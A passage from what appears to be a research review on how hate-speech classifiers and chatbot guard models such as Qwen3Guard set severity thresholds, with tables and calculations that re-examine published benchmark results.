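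Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko found a much wider spread when they tested a classifier trained on Wikipedia comments. It passed 96% of the normal tweets, and its recall depended heavily on the kind of abuse. They also sorted the tweets by topic, using the topics they had found in the Wikipedia corpus:

| Tweets | All topics | General topics | Profanity and identity topics | Wikipedia-like topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
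| Abusive (Founta) | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Hateful (Founta) | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| Racist (Waseem and Hovy) | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Sexist (Waseem and Hovy) | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.17 |

In the topic made up mostly of swear words and insults, the classifier caught 99% to 100% of each of the four kinds. Explicit wording was enough for it to flag sexism, which it otherwise missed three times out of four. It also wrongly flagged most of the normal tweets in this topic, but these were too few to account for many of its false alarms.

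That topic is too small to account for the whole spread. It contains 12% of the abusive tweets and 8% of the hateful ones, and without it recall would still be about 93% for the abusive tweets and 59% for the hateful ones. Many of the other abusive tweets probably contain swear words too, since the program assigned each tweet only to its most probable topic. The general topics do not explain much of the spread either, since recall within them still ranges from 94% to 29%.

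Mild abuse and implicit abuse are hard to tell apart in these data. A polite remark that women do not understand football is mild and contains no offensive words, so a classifier that misses it could have a high severity threshold or could detect only swearing. Separating the two explanations requires severe texts without offensive words and mild texts with them.

### Plain statements of different severity

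Diagnostic tests come closer to this, because their creators choose the wording. In *DEFVERIFY*, Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens (2024) tested whether classifiers follow the definition of hate speech that came with their training corpus. They used HateCheck, a set of 2,968 short and deliberately obvious test statements, 60.7% of them hateful. For each statement, they recorded which group it attacks, how it refers to the group, and whether it incites hate, discrimination or violence. They then trained classifiers on six corpora, including Davidson's, Founta's, Waseem and Hovy's, HateXplain and the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, and compared each classifier's results with its corpus's definition.

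Most of the classifiers performed poorly on HateCheck. The definition in Davidson's corpus mentions violence, hatred and insults to a group, but classifiers trained on it did well only on incitement to violence. Those trained on the Measuring Hate Speech corpus also recognised violence well and missed many of the less violent statements. A high severity threshold would produce this pattern, and subtle wording is an unlikely cause because HateCheck avoids it. However, violent statements have a recognisable vocabulary, so the classifiers may have learned words such as "kill" more reliably than the idea of severity.

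Classifiers trained on HateXplain do not fit the pattern, because they missed most of the hateful statements, whatever the statements incited. In HateXplain's training data, 27% of posts had the separate label "offensive", so a classifier could give that label to a statement that HateCheck counts as hateful. But when Khurana and colleagues tested the classifiers on 285 statements that were offensive without being hate speech, such as swearing, insults and threats to individuals, those trained on HateXplain mostly called them inoffensive. Classifiers trained on Davidson's corpus recognised about half of these statements as offensive, and those trained on Founta's about 60%. Both of these corpora are full of swearing and insults, so the result suggests that the classifiers had learned the particular phrases in their corpora better than the general category.

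Khurana and colleagues found that classifiers did not transfer any better between corpora with similar definitions than between corpora with different ones, so reading the definitions is not a reliable way to choose a training corpus.

### Who is being attacked

A classifier's recall depends on the target of the abuse, even when the wording is equally indirect. In *What Did You Learn To Hate?*, Bourgeade, Chiril and colleagues (2023) trained T5, a language model that outputs its labels as text, on several hate speech corpora from which they had removed tweets that were merely offensive or abusive. They then tested it on 6,196 tweets that express hatred implicitly. The table gives recall for three of the target groups.

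| Training corpus | Muslims | Black people | Immigrants and refugees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson (hate speech and harmless tweets) | 36% | 78% | 25% |
| Founta (hateful and normal tweets) | 82% | 79% | 47% |
| HatEval, tweets about immigrants | 70% | 52% | 67% |
| Waseem and Hovy, racism | 40% | 2% | 1% |

The last row comes from a single classifier, so the annotators' cut-point and the class share in training are the same in all three columns. All the test tweets are also implicit. Yet recall is 40% for tweets about Muslims and almost zero for the others. The most obvious explanation is that Waseem and Hovy's racist tweets are mostly about Islam. The tweets about Black people might also be milder on average, but that could hardly explain the last row, because the classifiers trained on Davidson's corpus had much higher recall on those tweets than on the ones about Muslims.

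The share of hateful tweets in each corpus does not explain the difference in results either. The Founta classifier caught more hateful tweets than the Davidson classifier, even though only 7% of its training tweets were hateful, compared with 26% of Davidson's. Because every test tweet was hateful, the experiment can't show how often either classifier wrongly flags other tweets, and part of the Founta classifier's advantage may come from flagging more tweets in general.

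In *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media*, Antypas and Camacho-Collados (2023) compared training on single corpora with training on a mixture of them. They collected 13 corpora, kept only the English tweets, and fine-tuned several language models. For BERTweet, a model pre-trained on tweets, the best single corpus was Measuring Hate Speech, which gave an average macro-F1 of 0.583 across the test sets. A mixed sample of the same size, about 5,290 tweets, gave 0.686.

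The difference was greatest on a corpus about prejudice against East Asian people during the COVID-19 pandemic, where the score was 0.133 after training on Measuring Hate Speech and 0.537 after training on the mixture. The test set has 746 hateful tweets and 21 harmless ones, so flagging every tweet would score 0.49. A score of 0.133 means the classifier caught at most 16% of the hateful tweets. Antypas and Camacho-Collados attribute the difficulty to the unusual topic, which the other corpora hardly cover. The mixture's score is not much better than flagging every tweet, so it is only weak evidence that the classifier had learned to recognise this kind of prejudice.

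The comparison does not isolate the effect of topic, because half of the tweets in the mixed sample were hateful, compared with a third of those from Measuring Hate Speech. That difference alone should lower the boundary. The mixed sample also combined the cut-points of many groups of annotators.

A classifier can also do poorly when the new corpus covers a narrower kind of harmful language. *A Dataset for Misogyny Detection in Polish Social Media* (2026) reports that classifiers trained on general harmful language in Polish did poorly on misogyny. One of them, HerBERT, was 76% accurate when fine-tuned on misogynistic and neutral posts, so the misogyny test was not simply too hard for that model.

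Topic can cause false alarms as well as misses, as it did for the classifiers that Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko trained only on comments about Wikipedia's own affairs. When the researchers instead removed the harmless comments on those affairs from the full corpus, recall rose for every kind of abuse, including from 0.62 to 0.67 for hateful tweets and from 0.26 to 0.30 for sexist ones. The share of normal tweets passed also rose slightly, from 0.96 to 0.97. The classifier had become better at telling abusive tweets from harmless ones, which moving a severity threshold could not have achieved, because a lower threshold flags more of both.

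### Class share in training

Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko also varied only the share of each class in the training data. Adding randomly chosen normal comments reduced false alarms but increased misses, while macro-F1 stayed near 0.90. Recall fell sharply for the hateful, racist and sexist tweets but only a little for the abusive ones.

A moving boundary would have this effect if most of the abusive tweets scored far above it and many of the other tweets scored close to it. The labels were unchanged, though someone who looked only at the results might conclude that the annotators had become more lenient. Tripling the training data from 10,000 comments to 30,000, at a fixed class share, made no difference to average recall or to false alarms.

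Khurana and colleagues got a similar result with a corpus of texts that people had written to fool hate speech classifiers. Just over half of its texts are hateful, and classifiers trained on it caught 90% of the hate speech in Davidson's corpus and 95% of that in HateXplain, much more than classifiers trained on the other corpora. To find out why, they made a smaller version of the corpus and a less balanced one. Only classifiers trained on the less balanced version did significantly worse on other corpora. The cross-corpus comparison counted only hateful texts, so it would favour any classifier with a low boundary.

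### Class share in the test set

The proportion of each class in a test set can change a classifier's score even if the classifier behaves the same way. This affects the largest drop in the recent literature covered here, which Ren and colleagues reported in July 2026. A classifier trained on OLID had a macro-F1 of 0.795 on OLID's test set and 0.431 on English tweets from MLMA. They attributed the drop of 0.364 to differences between the datasets, mainly in annotation standards.

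About half of the drop in macro-F1 comes from the different proportions of offensive tweets in the two test sets. Of the 860 tweets in OLID's test set, 240 are offensive, and the classifier caught 67.9% of them. Its macro-F1 of 0.795 implies that it wrongly flagged about 10% of the harmless tweets. In the MLMA test set, 88.2% of the tweets are offensive. If the classifier had caught offensive tweets and wrongly flagged harmless ones at the same rates there, its F1 would have been 0.80 for the offensive class but 0.42 for the harmless class, because the offensive tweets it missed, 28% of the test set, would have far outnumbered the harmless tweets it passed. The macro-F1 would have been 0.61, a drop of 0.18 without any change in the classifier's behaviour.

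The other half of the drop is real, but the score does not directly reveal which kind of mistake caused it. Flagging every tweet would give a macro-F1 of 0.47, and tossing a coin would give 0.41. These two imaginary classifiers would both get 0.43:

| | Offensive tweets flagged | Harmless tweets flagged | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses most of the abuse | 41% | 10% | 0.43 |
| Flags nearly everything | 86% | 100% | 0.43 |

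The classifier in the bottom row flags harmless tweets more often than offensive ones. Assuming the real classifier did not do this, it missed at least 45% of the offensive tweets. Ren and colleagues' explanation also suggests that it often missed offensive tweets, as they say that MLMA contains many indirect expressions of discrimination without explicit profanity.

However, the assumption might be wrong. MLMA's collectors searched for slurs, so some of its harmless tweets probably contain them, and a classifier that reacts to offensive words could flag those tweets while missing politely worded discrimination. Misses would also be strange if severity were the main cause, because OLID's annotators labelled strictly and a classifier trained on their labels should have a low threshold. The experiment changes the cut-point, topic, explicitness and class share at once, and explicitness seems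 the most likely cause of the misses.

### How researchers redraw the line

As described earlier, researchers move the cut-point when they merge labels. They can also leave some texts out. Here are four ways of treating the 19,190 "offensive" tweets in Davidson's corpus, with the resulting share of positive labels:

| Treatment of the "offensive" tweets | Positive share |
|---|---|
| All count as not hateful | 5.8% |
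| Leave them out | 25.6% |
| Count them as hateful if at least one annotator said so, and leave out the rest | about 53% |
| All count as hateful | 83.2% |

Researchers use all of these rules. *When Does Hate Transfer?* (2026), a comparison across languages, treats merely offensive texts as not hateful. Bourgeade and colleagues excluded them. *Self-Train, Then Buy* (2026) counted a tweet as hateful if it received even one vote for hate, and tweets with only one such vote made up 69.8% of its hateful examples from Davidson's corpus. *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* (2026) counts offensive tweets as hateful, and warns that this may inflate recall on corpora that defined abuse more broadly. The same classifier could therefore look too permissive in one of these studies and too strict in another.

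Leaving out texts that are offensive but not hateful removes much of the middle of the severity scale, where differences between thresholds would show up. In *LLMs and Finetuning* (Nasir, Sharma and Jaidka, 2023), the best classifiers for each test corpus had cross-corpus F1 scores between 0.95 and 1. The study used OLID's non-offensive tweets but only 1,074 of its 4,640 offensive ones, all hateful, and it dropped Founta's "abusive" class. A classifier with a boundary almost anywhere between harmless and hateful could do well on such a test. The scores may also be too high because some of the underlying language models had seen 1,000 examples from each of the nine corpora, and because, as Nasir and colleagues suspected, three of the test sets may have been part of the models' original training data.

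Results are much worse when the test includes the middle category, posts that are offensive but not hate speech. *To Jev or Not?* (2026) tested models on sorting posts into hate speech, offensive language and normal content. The model Laya labelled 46% of the offensive posts as hate and 32% as normal, so it got only 22% right. A single misplaced threshold would not produce errors in both directions. In *Cross-Platform Chinese Offensive Comment Detection via Dual-Threshold Hard Example Mining* (2026), annotators' disagreements with the original labels were also concentrated near a border, the one between implicit offence and normal text.

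When Khurana and colleagues removed the middle class, offensive texts, from Davidson's corpus, Founta's corpus and HateXplain, the classifiers trained on them were more accurate on most aspects of HateCheck. Classifiers trained on the extremes can evidently classify many plain hateful statements correctly. But in Davidson's corpus, removing the middle class also raises the share of hate speech from 5.8% to 25.6% and leaves the classifier with one fewer label to choose by mistake. Any of these changes could explain the improvement.

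### Same texts, different labels

A clean test of the label cut-point would keep the texts the same and change only the labels. In the table comparing the designs, "varied" means the researchers deliberately changed a property, "fixed" means it stayed the same, and "mixed in" means it changed along with something else.

| Experiment | Cut-point | Topic | Explicitness | Class share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
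| Swamy and colleagues, four corpora | mixed in | mixed in | mixed in | mixed in |
| Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko, adding normal comments | fixed | fixed | fixed | varied |
| Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko, training on one group of topics | fixed | varied | mixed in | fixed |
| Bourgeade and colleagues, one classifier on several target groups | fixed | varied | fixed | fixed |
| Antypas and Camacho-Collados, single corpus or mixture | mixed in | varied | mixed in | mixed in |
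| Khurana and colleagues, removing the offensive class | mixed in | mixed in | mixed in | mixed in |
| Ren and colleagues, OLID to MLMA | mixed in | mixed in | mixed in | mixed in |
| Binns and colleagues, men's or women's labels | varied | fixed | fixed | follows from the labels |

The last row is an older experiment by Binns, Veale and colleagues (2017), from *Like trainer, like bot?*. They took Wikipedia comments that both men and women had rated for toxicity on a five-option scale. For each comment they drew ten ratings at random from the men and ten from the women, allowing repeats, and averaged each set. They trained ten classifiers on the men's averages, ten on the women's and ten on a mixture. The classifiers were simple and used counts of words and word pairs.

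On average, the women's toxicity scores were lower by 0.043, so their labels were slightly more lenient. The classifiers trained on them should therefore have flagged slightly less. In fact, their recall was one percentage point higher than that of the classifiers trained on men's labels:

| | Recall on men's labels | Recall on women's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on men's labels | 46% | 42% |
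| Trained on women's labels | 47% | 43% |

A one-point difference in the wrong direction is weak evidence against the theory, because the labels differed by only 0.043, less than a twentieth of a step on the rating scale, which would hardly move a boundary. Changing the test labels had a larger effect than changing the training labels. Both groups of classifiers had lower recall on the comments that women rated toxic. Women also agreed with each other less than men did, so their labels may have been harder to predict for reasons unrelated to severity.

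Caselli and colleagues' relabelled version of OLID offers a much larger contrast on the same tweets. Researchers could train one classifier on each set of labels and test both on a third corpus whose comments have severity ratings. If the classifiers carry over the severity thresholds in their training labels, the one trained on the original labels should flag more mild insults, and the two should differ little on threats. Researchers would need to report friendly swearing separately, since the new labels also exclude profanity that has no target.

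## Do the safety filters of chatbots show the same effect?

The guard models used with chatbots also pass mild material much more often than severe material. Tests that grade chatbots' answers by severity show this clearly, though it is less clear that the training data causes it. When judging users' questions, the same guard model can look too strict on one benchmark and too lenient on another.

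### What a guard model judges

Abuse is a small part of what guard models detect. Qwen3Guard, a family of guard models that Alibaba's Qwen team described in October 2025, has nine categories of harm. Insults, threats and hate speech all belong to one, "unethical acts". The others include instructions for violence, leaked personal data and copyright violations.

Severity also means something different here. *BingoGuard* (Yin, Laban and colleagues, 2025) describes five possible answers to someone who asks how to build a bomb. The mildest is a refusal, followed by a discussion of why bombs are illegal, a general outline of the process, detailed steps, and finally usable instructions with links to materials and encouragement to use them. The severity of these answers depends mostly on how much they would help someone who wanted to do harm, and none of them has to contain a rude word.

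Questions are harder to grade, because the harm depends on how the chatbot replies. If someone asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, the chatbot might reply with a safety warning or with a recipe for poisonous gas. A filter that checks only the question has to classify it without the reply. If a second filter checks the reply, the first can let the question through, and the second can still block the recipe.

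The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* calls the cautious approach "prevent-at-source" and the permissive one "trust-but-verify". The Qwen team suspects that this difference is why labels differ more between benchmarks for questions than for answers. If so, annotators may label a borderline question "safe" because they expect something else to catch a bad answer, not because they think the question is harmless. One version of Qwen3Guard supports this arrangement. According to Qwen's announcement, it grades the question first, then grades the answer token by token while the chatbot is still writing.

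Guard-model benchmarks are at least as inconsistent as social-media corpora. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) examined nine safety datasets in order to combine them, and found similar violations under different names and some datasets with only "safe" and "unsafe" labels. Translating the old labels into a shared scheme would have introduced errors, so the paper relabelled everything, accepting a label automatically only when three language models agreed on both the verdict and the type of harm.

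Tests of the chatbots themselves have the same problem, since they need a judge, often another language model, to decide which answers count as harmful. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) compared 12 wordings of the judge's instructions on the same answers from six chatbots. For requests involving copyright, the share of answers that the judge classified as harmful varied by 39.6 percentage points. Only the wording changed, so this is good evidence that instructions can substantially shift the threshold for harm. The ranking of the chatbots was more stable, with an average correlation of 0.89 between wordings.

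### The "controversial" label

Qwen3Guard's third label came from the experiment mentioned earlier, in which doubling the safe examples made a guard model more permissive. That model labeled some borderline test items "safe" that a model trained on an even split labeled "unsafe". The Qwen team did not publish the size of the effect.

The team then used this effect to find borderline examples. It wanted a "controversial" label for content that some policies would forbid and others would allow, and its data contained few examples of this kind. The procedure was:

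1. Divide the training data into two halves.
2. Train two models on the first half, one with extra safe examples and one with extra unsafe examples.
3. Run both models on the second half, and label an item "controversial" if their verdicts conflict.
4. Swap the halves and repeat.

The final model learns all three labels. In strict mode, "controversial" counts as unsafe, and in loose mode it counts as safe.

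The team chose its ratios of safe to unsafe examples by trial on a validation set and did not publish them, but suppose one model trains on two safe examples for every unsafe one, and the other on the reverse. By the correction for class share, the first model should flag an item if a model trained on balanced data would give it a probability of being unsafe above 2/3, and the second if that probability is above 1/3. The two models therefore conflict, and the item is labeled "controversial", when the probability is between 1/3 and 2/3. These are items that a classifier can't confidently label as safe or unsafe, which may not be the same as items that people or policies disagree about.

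Results in other languages suggest that the difference matters. On RTP-LX, a multilingual benchmark of prompts, the largest model (8B parameters) has an F1 of 92.1 in English in strict mode and 74.8 in loose mode. Averaged over 30 less common languages, the scores are 83.9 and 43.9. The gap is probably wider because the model's classifications are less certain in those languages and it uses the "controversial" label more often, not because policies disagree that much more about harmful text in them.

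The technical report also contradicts itself about the two models. It first explains that extra safe examples make a model more permissive, but then describes the model with extra safe examples as the strict one, which tends to predict "unsafe". The diagram's caption mentions only "reweighted samples", Qwen's announcement doesn't mention the ratios, and there seems to be no later version that corrects the error.

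Somebody most likely swapped the two descriptions, because the first account agrees with both the formula and Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko's experiments on Wikipedia comments. The "controversial" labels would be the same either way, since they mark conflicts between the two models regardless of which is called strict. But anyone who followed the description to build a strict filter would probably get a permissive one.

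### One model, two modes

Here are the 8B model's F1 scores on seven English benchmarks of questions. The last row gives the average for each mode, calculated from the scores above it.

| Benchmark | Strict mode | Loose mode |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1 | 82.5 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.5 | 97.4 |
| HarmBench | 100.0 | 98.5 |
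| WildGuardTest | 88.9 | 85.6 |
| Average | 86.2 | 86.3 |

Loose mode is 12.5 points better on OpenAI's benchmark and 15.4 points worse on Aegis. The Qwen team attributes this to OpenAI's guidelines being more permissive, and we can check that explanation without knowing the share of each class in either benchmark.

Switching from loose to strict mode adds the controversial questions to the flagged ones and changes nothing else. Let $n$ be the number of questions flagged in loose mode, $u$ the number that the benchmark labels unsafe, $k$ the number of controversial questions, and $r$ the share of those that the benchmark labels unsafe. Then

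$$F_{\text{strict}} = \frac{(n+u)\,F_{\text{loose}} + k \cdot 2r}{n+u+k}$$

The strict score is a weighted average of the loose score and $2r$. On OpenAI's benchmark, the strict score is lower than the loose one, so $2r$ must be lower than both. This puts it below 0.688, so at most 34% of the controversial questions there have an "unsafe" label. On Aegis, $2r$ must be above 0.914, so at least 46% do. The two benchmarks therefore differ in how they treat questions that Qwen3Guard puts in the same grade. However, they contain different questions, and those in Aegis may be somewhat worse.

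The Qwen team reports an average of 90.0 for this model, counting only the better mode's score on each benchmark. Either mode alone averages about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard, an earlier guard model. A company that knows its own policy could reasonably pick one mode, but it would have to find out which one suits that policy.

On benchmarks of answers, the choice of mode matters much less. It changes the score by 6.3 points on SafeRLHF and by less than two points on the other six.

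### Three rules for the same items

Benchmarks such as Aegis and OpenAI's differ in content as well as labels. FlexBench, the tiered test set from the first section, keeps the content fixed and varies how severe it must be to count as harmful. Released by Ding and colleagues in February 2026, it has 2,000 questions and 2,000 answers (each with the question that prompted it) from existing benchmarks, sorted into five tiers of severity: benign, low, moderate, high and extreme. In the hate and harassment category, a question that uses a slur is moderate, systematic hate speech is high, and incitement to violence is extreme. This category covers only 282 of the questions and 211 of the answers.

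A language model suggested the tier of each item, and human annotators checked it in two rounds. They agreed with the model on 69.9% of the questions and 63.2% of the answers. Seeing the model's suggestions may have influenced them, so they might have agreed even less often if they had labelled the items from scratch.

The strict rule allows only the benign tier, the moderate rule also allows the low tier, and the loose rule forbids only the top two tiers. For each rule, Ding and colleagues used a separate set of items to choose a new threshold for the guard models. They instead gave written instructions to general-purpose models such as GPT-5. The first row of the table is calculated from the class shares (50%, 37.5% and 25%). The other rows are the published F1 scores.

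| | Questions, strict | Questions, moderate | Questions, loose | Answers, strict | Answers, moderate | Answers, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everything | 66.67 | 54.55 | 40.00 | 66.67 | 54.55 | 40.00 |
| GPT-5 | 70.95 | 77.56 | 71.29 | 74.07 | 81.32 | 76.90 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70.75 | 67.97 | 66.07 | 74.30 | 78.06 | 70.22 |
| Doubao-1.8 | 78.07 | 79.90 | 73.80 | 73.53 | 81.15 | 73.72 |
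| Qwen3Guard-8B | 83.01 | 75.23 | 67.06 | 69.16 | 81.16 | 79.52 |
| WildGuard-7B | 78.76 | 74.41 | 59.20 | 66.67 | 54.55 | 74.61 |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 66.67 | 54.00 | 56.63 | 66.67 | 70.48 | 69.65 |
| BingoGuard-8B | 81.83 | 72.53 | 68.31 | 74.80 | 78.35 | 76.61 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF-8B | – | – | – | 74.54 | 81.96 | 74.15 |

Qwen3Guard's score on questions falls from 83.01 under the strict rule to 67.06 under the loose one. Ding and colleagues highlight this as a 19.2% drop, which is a relative figure equal to about 16 points. They take drops like this as a sign that existing guard models can't adapt to different rules, and they use this to argue for FlexGuard, a model that scores severity from 0 to 100.

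However, unsafe questions are also half as common under the loose rule. A filter that catches 83% of unsafe questions and wrongly flags 17% of safe ones under both rules would have an F1 of 83.0 under the strict rule and 70.9 under the loose one. A filter that catches 90% and wrongly flags 27% would go from 83.0 to 66.4. Qwen3Guard's 67.06 is between these two loose-rule scores, so the lower share of unsafe questions could account for most or all of its drop.

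Four of the published scores are exactly those of a program that flags everything: LlamaGuard3's two strict scores, and WildGuard's scores on answers under the strict and moderate rules. The procedure for choosing thresholds probably set them so low that the filters flagged everything. On answers under the moderate rule, WildGuard scores 77.54 with its original verdicts, so the new threshold lowered its score by 23 points.

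However, scoring exactly what a filter would get by flagging everything doesn't prove that it did so. WildGuard's original verdicts also score 66.67 on answers under the strict rule, but they can't have flagged every answer, because they don't score the 54.55 that doing so would give under the moderate rule.

### Which tiers get through

The original verdicts are more useful for locating a model's decision boundary because they stay the same while the rule changes. Ding and colleagues also published these scores, and we can use them to estimate how much of each tier a model flagged.

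If a model flags $N$ items, $U$ items are unsafe under a rule, and its F1 is $F$, then the number of unsafe items it flags is

$$\frac{F\,(N+U)}{2}$$

When classifying answers, Qwen3Guard's strict mode has an F1 of 0.6897 under the strict rule ($U = 1000$) and 0.7940 under the moderate rule ($U = 750$). If it flagged 600 answers, 552 of them would be unsafe under the strict rule and 536 under the moderate rule. The difference of 16 must come from the low tier, which contains 250 answers.

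We don't know that it flagged 600 answers, but the total has to be between 526 and 791, with between 6 and 20 from the low tier. This is because the number flagged in each tier can't be below zero or above the number of answers in that tier. The table gives these ranges for each mode and tier. They are approximate because the published scores are averages of three runs.

| Qwen3Guard-8B | Low tier flagged | Moderate tier flagged | High and extreme tiers flagged |
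|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, strict mode | 74–88% | 76–96% | 66–100% |
| Questions, loose mode | 6–14% | 26–29% | 61–100% |
| Answers, strict mode | 2–8% | 44–45% | 80–100% |
| Answers, loose mode | 1–5% | 44–45% | 84–100% |

The model lets through almost all low-tier answers and more than half of moderate-tier answers in either mode. The same calculation gives similar results for WildGuard, LlamaGuard3, BingoGuard and PKU-SafeRLHF, none of which flagged more than 7% of low-tier answers or more than 47% of moderate-tier ones.

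Strict mode is much stricter about questions than about answers, the reverse of "trust-but-verify". The tiers for the two don't match exactly, because questions are graded by the harm they might lead to and answers by the harm they contain. Letting the low tier through may not be a mistake, since Ding and colleagues recommend in their scoring guide that a chatbot answer low-tier questions normally.

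### Detection by severity

Yin and colleagues measured the effect of severity directly. Their test set has 988 answers on 11 harmful topics, at four levels of severity above "safe". Language models rewrote harmful answers to fit each level, and people checked the results. Several annotators graded a sample of 200 answers, and their agreement was reasonable but not high (Krippendorff's alpha = 0.67). The table shows the percentage of answers at each level that each model flagged as unsafe.

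| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard2-8B | 8.5 | 39.7 | 73.4 | 65.6 |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 10.2 | 46.4 | 77.3 | 75.3 |
| MD-Judge-7B | 17.2 | 62.3 | 90.3 | 90.4 |
| WildGuard-7B | 6.5 | 50.0 | 86.0 | 83.4 |
| ShieldGemma-7B | 14.7 | 69.9 | 93.6 | 94.3 |
| GPT-4o | 21.1 | 68.5 | 93.4 | 93.3 |
| BingoGuard-8B | 19.3 | 75.2 | 95.2 | 96.7 |

Every model passed most level 1 answers and flagged most level 3 answers. This is close to the pattern in FlexBench, although a different team wrote the answers and defined the levels.

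The cause is harder to establish. Yin and colleagues suspect that WildGuard's training data consists mostly of answers at levels 3 and 4, which would make it an example of selective collection. But the detection rate of GPT-4o, a general-purpose model not specially trained as a filter, rises in much the same way, so severe answers may just be easier to recognise. LlamaGuard2 also flagged fewer answers at level 4 than at level 3, which would not happen if its threshold depended only on severity.

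BingoGuard's development provides better evidence about training data. In early experiments, adding level 1 answers to the training set improved detection on the team's own test but lowered scores on other benchmarks, perhaps because other policies count such answers as safe. Yin and colleagues therefore left level 1 answers out of the training data for the yes-or-no task, and the finished model labels about four-fifths of level 1 answers as safe.

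This is the closest thing here to a direct test of whether a guard model trained without mild examples lets them through. But the team did not publish figures for the version trained with level 1, and adding unsafe answers would also have changed the balance of safe and unsafe examples.

In a related experiment, Yin and colleagues kept the size of the training set fixed. They trained a first version of the model, found harmful answers that it wrongly passed, and used them to replace easier ones. Detection on their test set rose from 75.9% to 79.2%. The replacements came from levels 2 to 4, and the procedure tried the most severe ones first, so they were harder to detect but not necessarily milder. Detection was almost the same, at 78.9%, when the model was not also trained to grade severity.

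The probability that a guard model assigns to "unsafe" is a poor measure of severity. The test set has 279 questions with several answers each. Ranking the answers by probability gave a different order from ranking them by severity for 56 questions with LlamaGuard3, 70 with MD-Judge and 80 with BingoGuard.

Yin and colleagues also report that LlamaGuard3's average probability for unsafe answers is above 0.9 at every severity level. That average must cover only the answers it flagged, since it passed about 90% of level 1 answers. LlamaGuard3 therefore seems about as confident when it flags a mild answer as when it flags a severe one.

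### The same sentence through seven filters

The tests so far have compared guard models with labels, whereas *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared seven moderation systems with each other, using more than 1.3 million artificial sentences. Most of the sentences combined the name of one of 125 groups with a hateful phrase, and some also included a call to act on it. The systems were Perspective API, two specialised moderation services from OpenAI and Mistral, and four general-purpose language models from 2024.

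On the hateful sentences, the average score ranged from 0.514 for Perspective to 0.943 for Mistral's moderation service. These averages don't directly show which system is strictest, because a score of 0.5 means different things in different systems. Fasching and Lelkes estimated that OpenAI's service flags text that scores above about 0.40, and Mistral's flags text above about 0.63. Mistral's threshold is higher, but its scores are so high that most hateful sentences should score well above it.

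The scores also depend on who is being attacked. OpenAI's service gave hateful sentences about Christians an average score of 0.814, and the same sentences about "woke people" 0.417. Mistral's service gave them 0.970 and 0.943. A platform that switched between the two services would change its treatment of some groups much more than others. Bourgeade and colleagues found similar differences between target groups in classifiers trained on tweets, but here the sentences are identical apart from the name of the group.

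For the general-purpose models, even the threshold varied by group. When a sentence contained certain slurs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o labelled it as hate speech almost regardless of the score they had given it. For Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3, the threshold was usually between 0.4 and 0.6.

The systems disagreed most visibly about friendly sentences containing slurs, such as one that calls all members of a group great people but uses a slur to name the group. For slurs against Black people, Claude scored these sentences between 0.855 and 0.998, while OpenAI's service scored them between 0.018 and 0.142. Neither is obviously wrong. The systems seem to differ in whether they treat a slur as harmful in itself, and moving a threshold along a single scale of severity would not resolve that difference.

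Fasching and Lelkes varied the strength of the calls to action, from mild hostility to specific instructions, but they mainly compared groups and systems. Their results show that the choice of filter matters a great deal, but they don't show that filters miss mild hatred more than severe hatred. The language models they tested are also old now, although the nine newer ones that Sachdeva and Boudol tested still differed in how readily they flagged hate speech.

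### Guard models released in 2026

Most developers still test new guard models on benchmarks with fixed labels. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes a model with 0.3 billion parameters whose average score is within 1.4 points of that of the best model, which is much larger. Its F1 is 85.2 on Aegis 2.0, 87.5 on WildGuard and 99.0 on HarmBench. We can tell little from the HarmBench score about how severe content must be before the model flags it, because Qwen3Guard's score on HarmBench questions hardly changed between strict and loose mode.

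LLaDA-Guard, the model in *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), ranks unsafe items above safe ones, but it does well mainly because its scores also work with a fixed threshold. Llama Guard 3 and 4 are about 95% and 93% accurate on PHTest, which tests whether filters block too much, but they lag behind on benchmarks that mix safe and unsafe items. A high threshold for calling an item unsafe would produce both results.

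Guard models can also react to particular words, as social-media classifiers do to swearing. The same study used NotInject, a test made up of harmless prompts that contain words typical of prompt injection, an attack that inserts instructions into a chatbot's input. Qwen3Guard, WildGuard and another guard model, Granite, became more likely to flag the harmless prompts as the number of these words increased, while LLaDA-Guard flagged none of them.

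Image filters have similar difficulties when the rules change. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tested whether models change their verdict on an image when a different policy applies to it. Several could recognise risky content but did not consistently adjust their decision to the policy. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026), which covers both images and text, uses a guard model that produces a continuous risk score, with a separate threshold set for each benchmark.

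## What does a misplaced threshold cost in content moderation?

Suppose 200 of the 10,000 posts on a platform break its rules. As in the earlier model, severity averages 2 for forbidden posts and 0 for permitted ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. A classifier with its boundary at 1 catches 168 of the forbidden posts and wrongly flags about 1,555 permitted ones. A classifier with its boundary at 2, which could result from training on threats instead of insults, catches 100 and wrongly flags about 223.

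Moving the boundary from 1 to 2 therefore flags 1,332 fewer permitted posts but misses 68 more forbidden ones, or about 20 fewer false flags for each extra miss. Even with the boundary at 2, more than two thirds of flagged posts are permitted, because permitted posts are 49 times as common as forbidden ones.

### How sure should a platform be?

Whether 20 wrongful removals are worse than one miss depends on what each mistake costs. Let $p$ be the probability that a post breaks the rules, $C_{FP}$ the cost of a wrongful removal and $C_{FN}$ the cost of a miss. Removing the post has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$, and leaving it up has an expected cost of $p\,C_{FN}$. Removal is the cheaper option when

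$$p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP} + C_{FN}}$$

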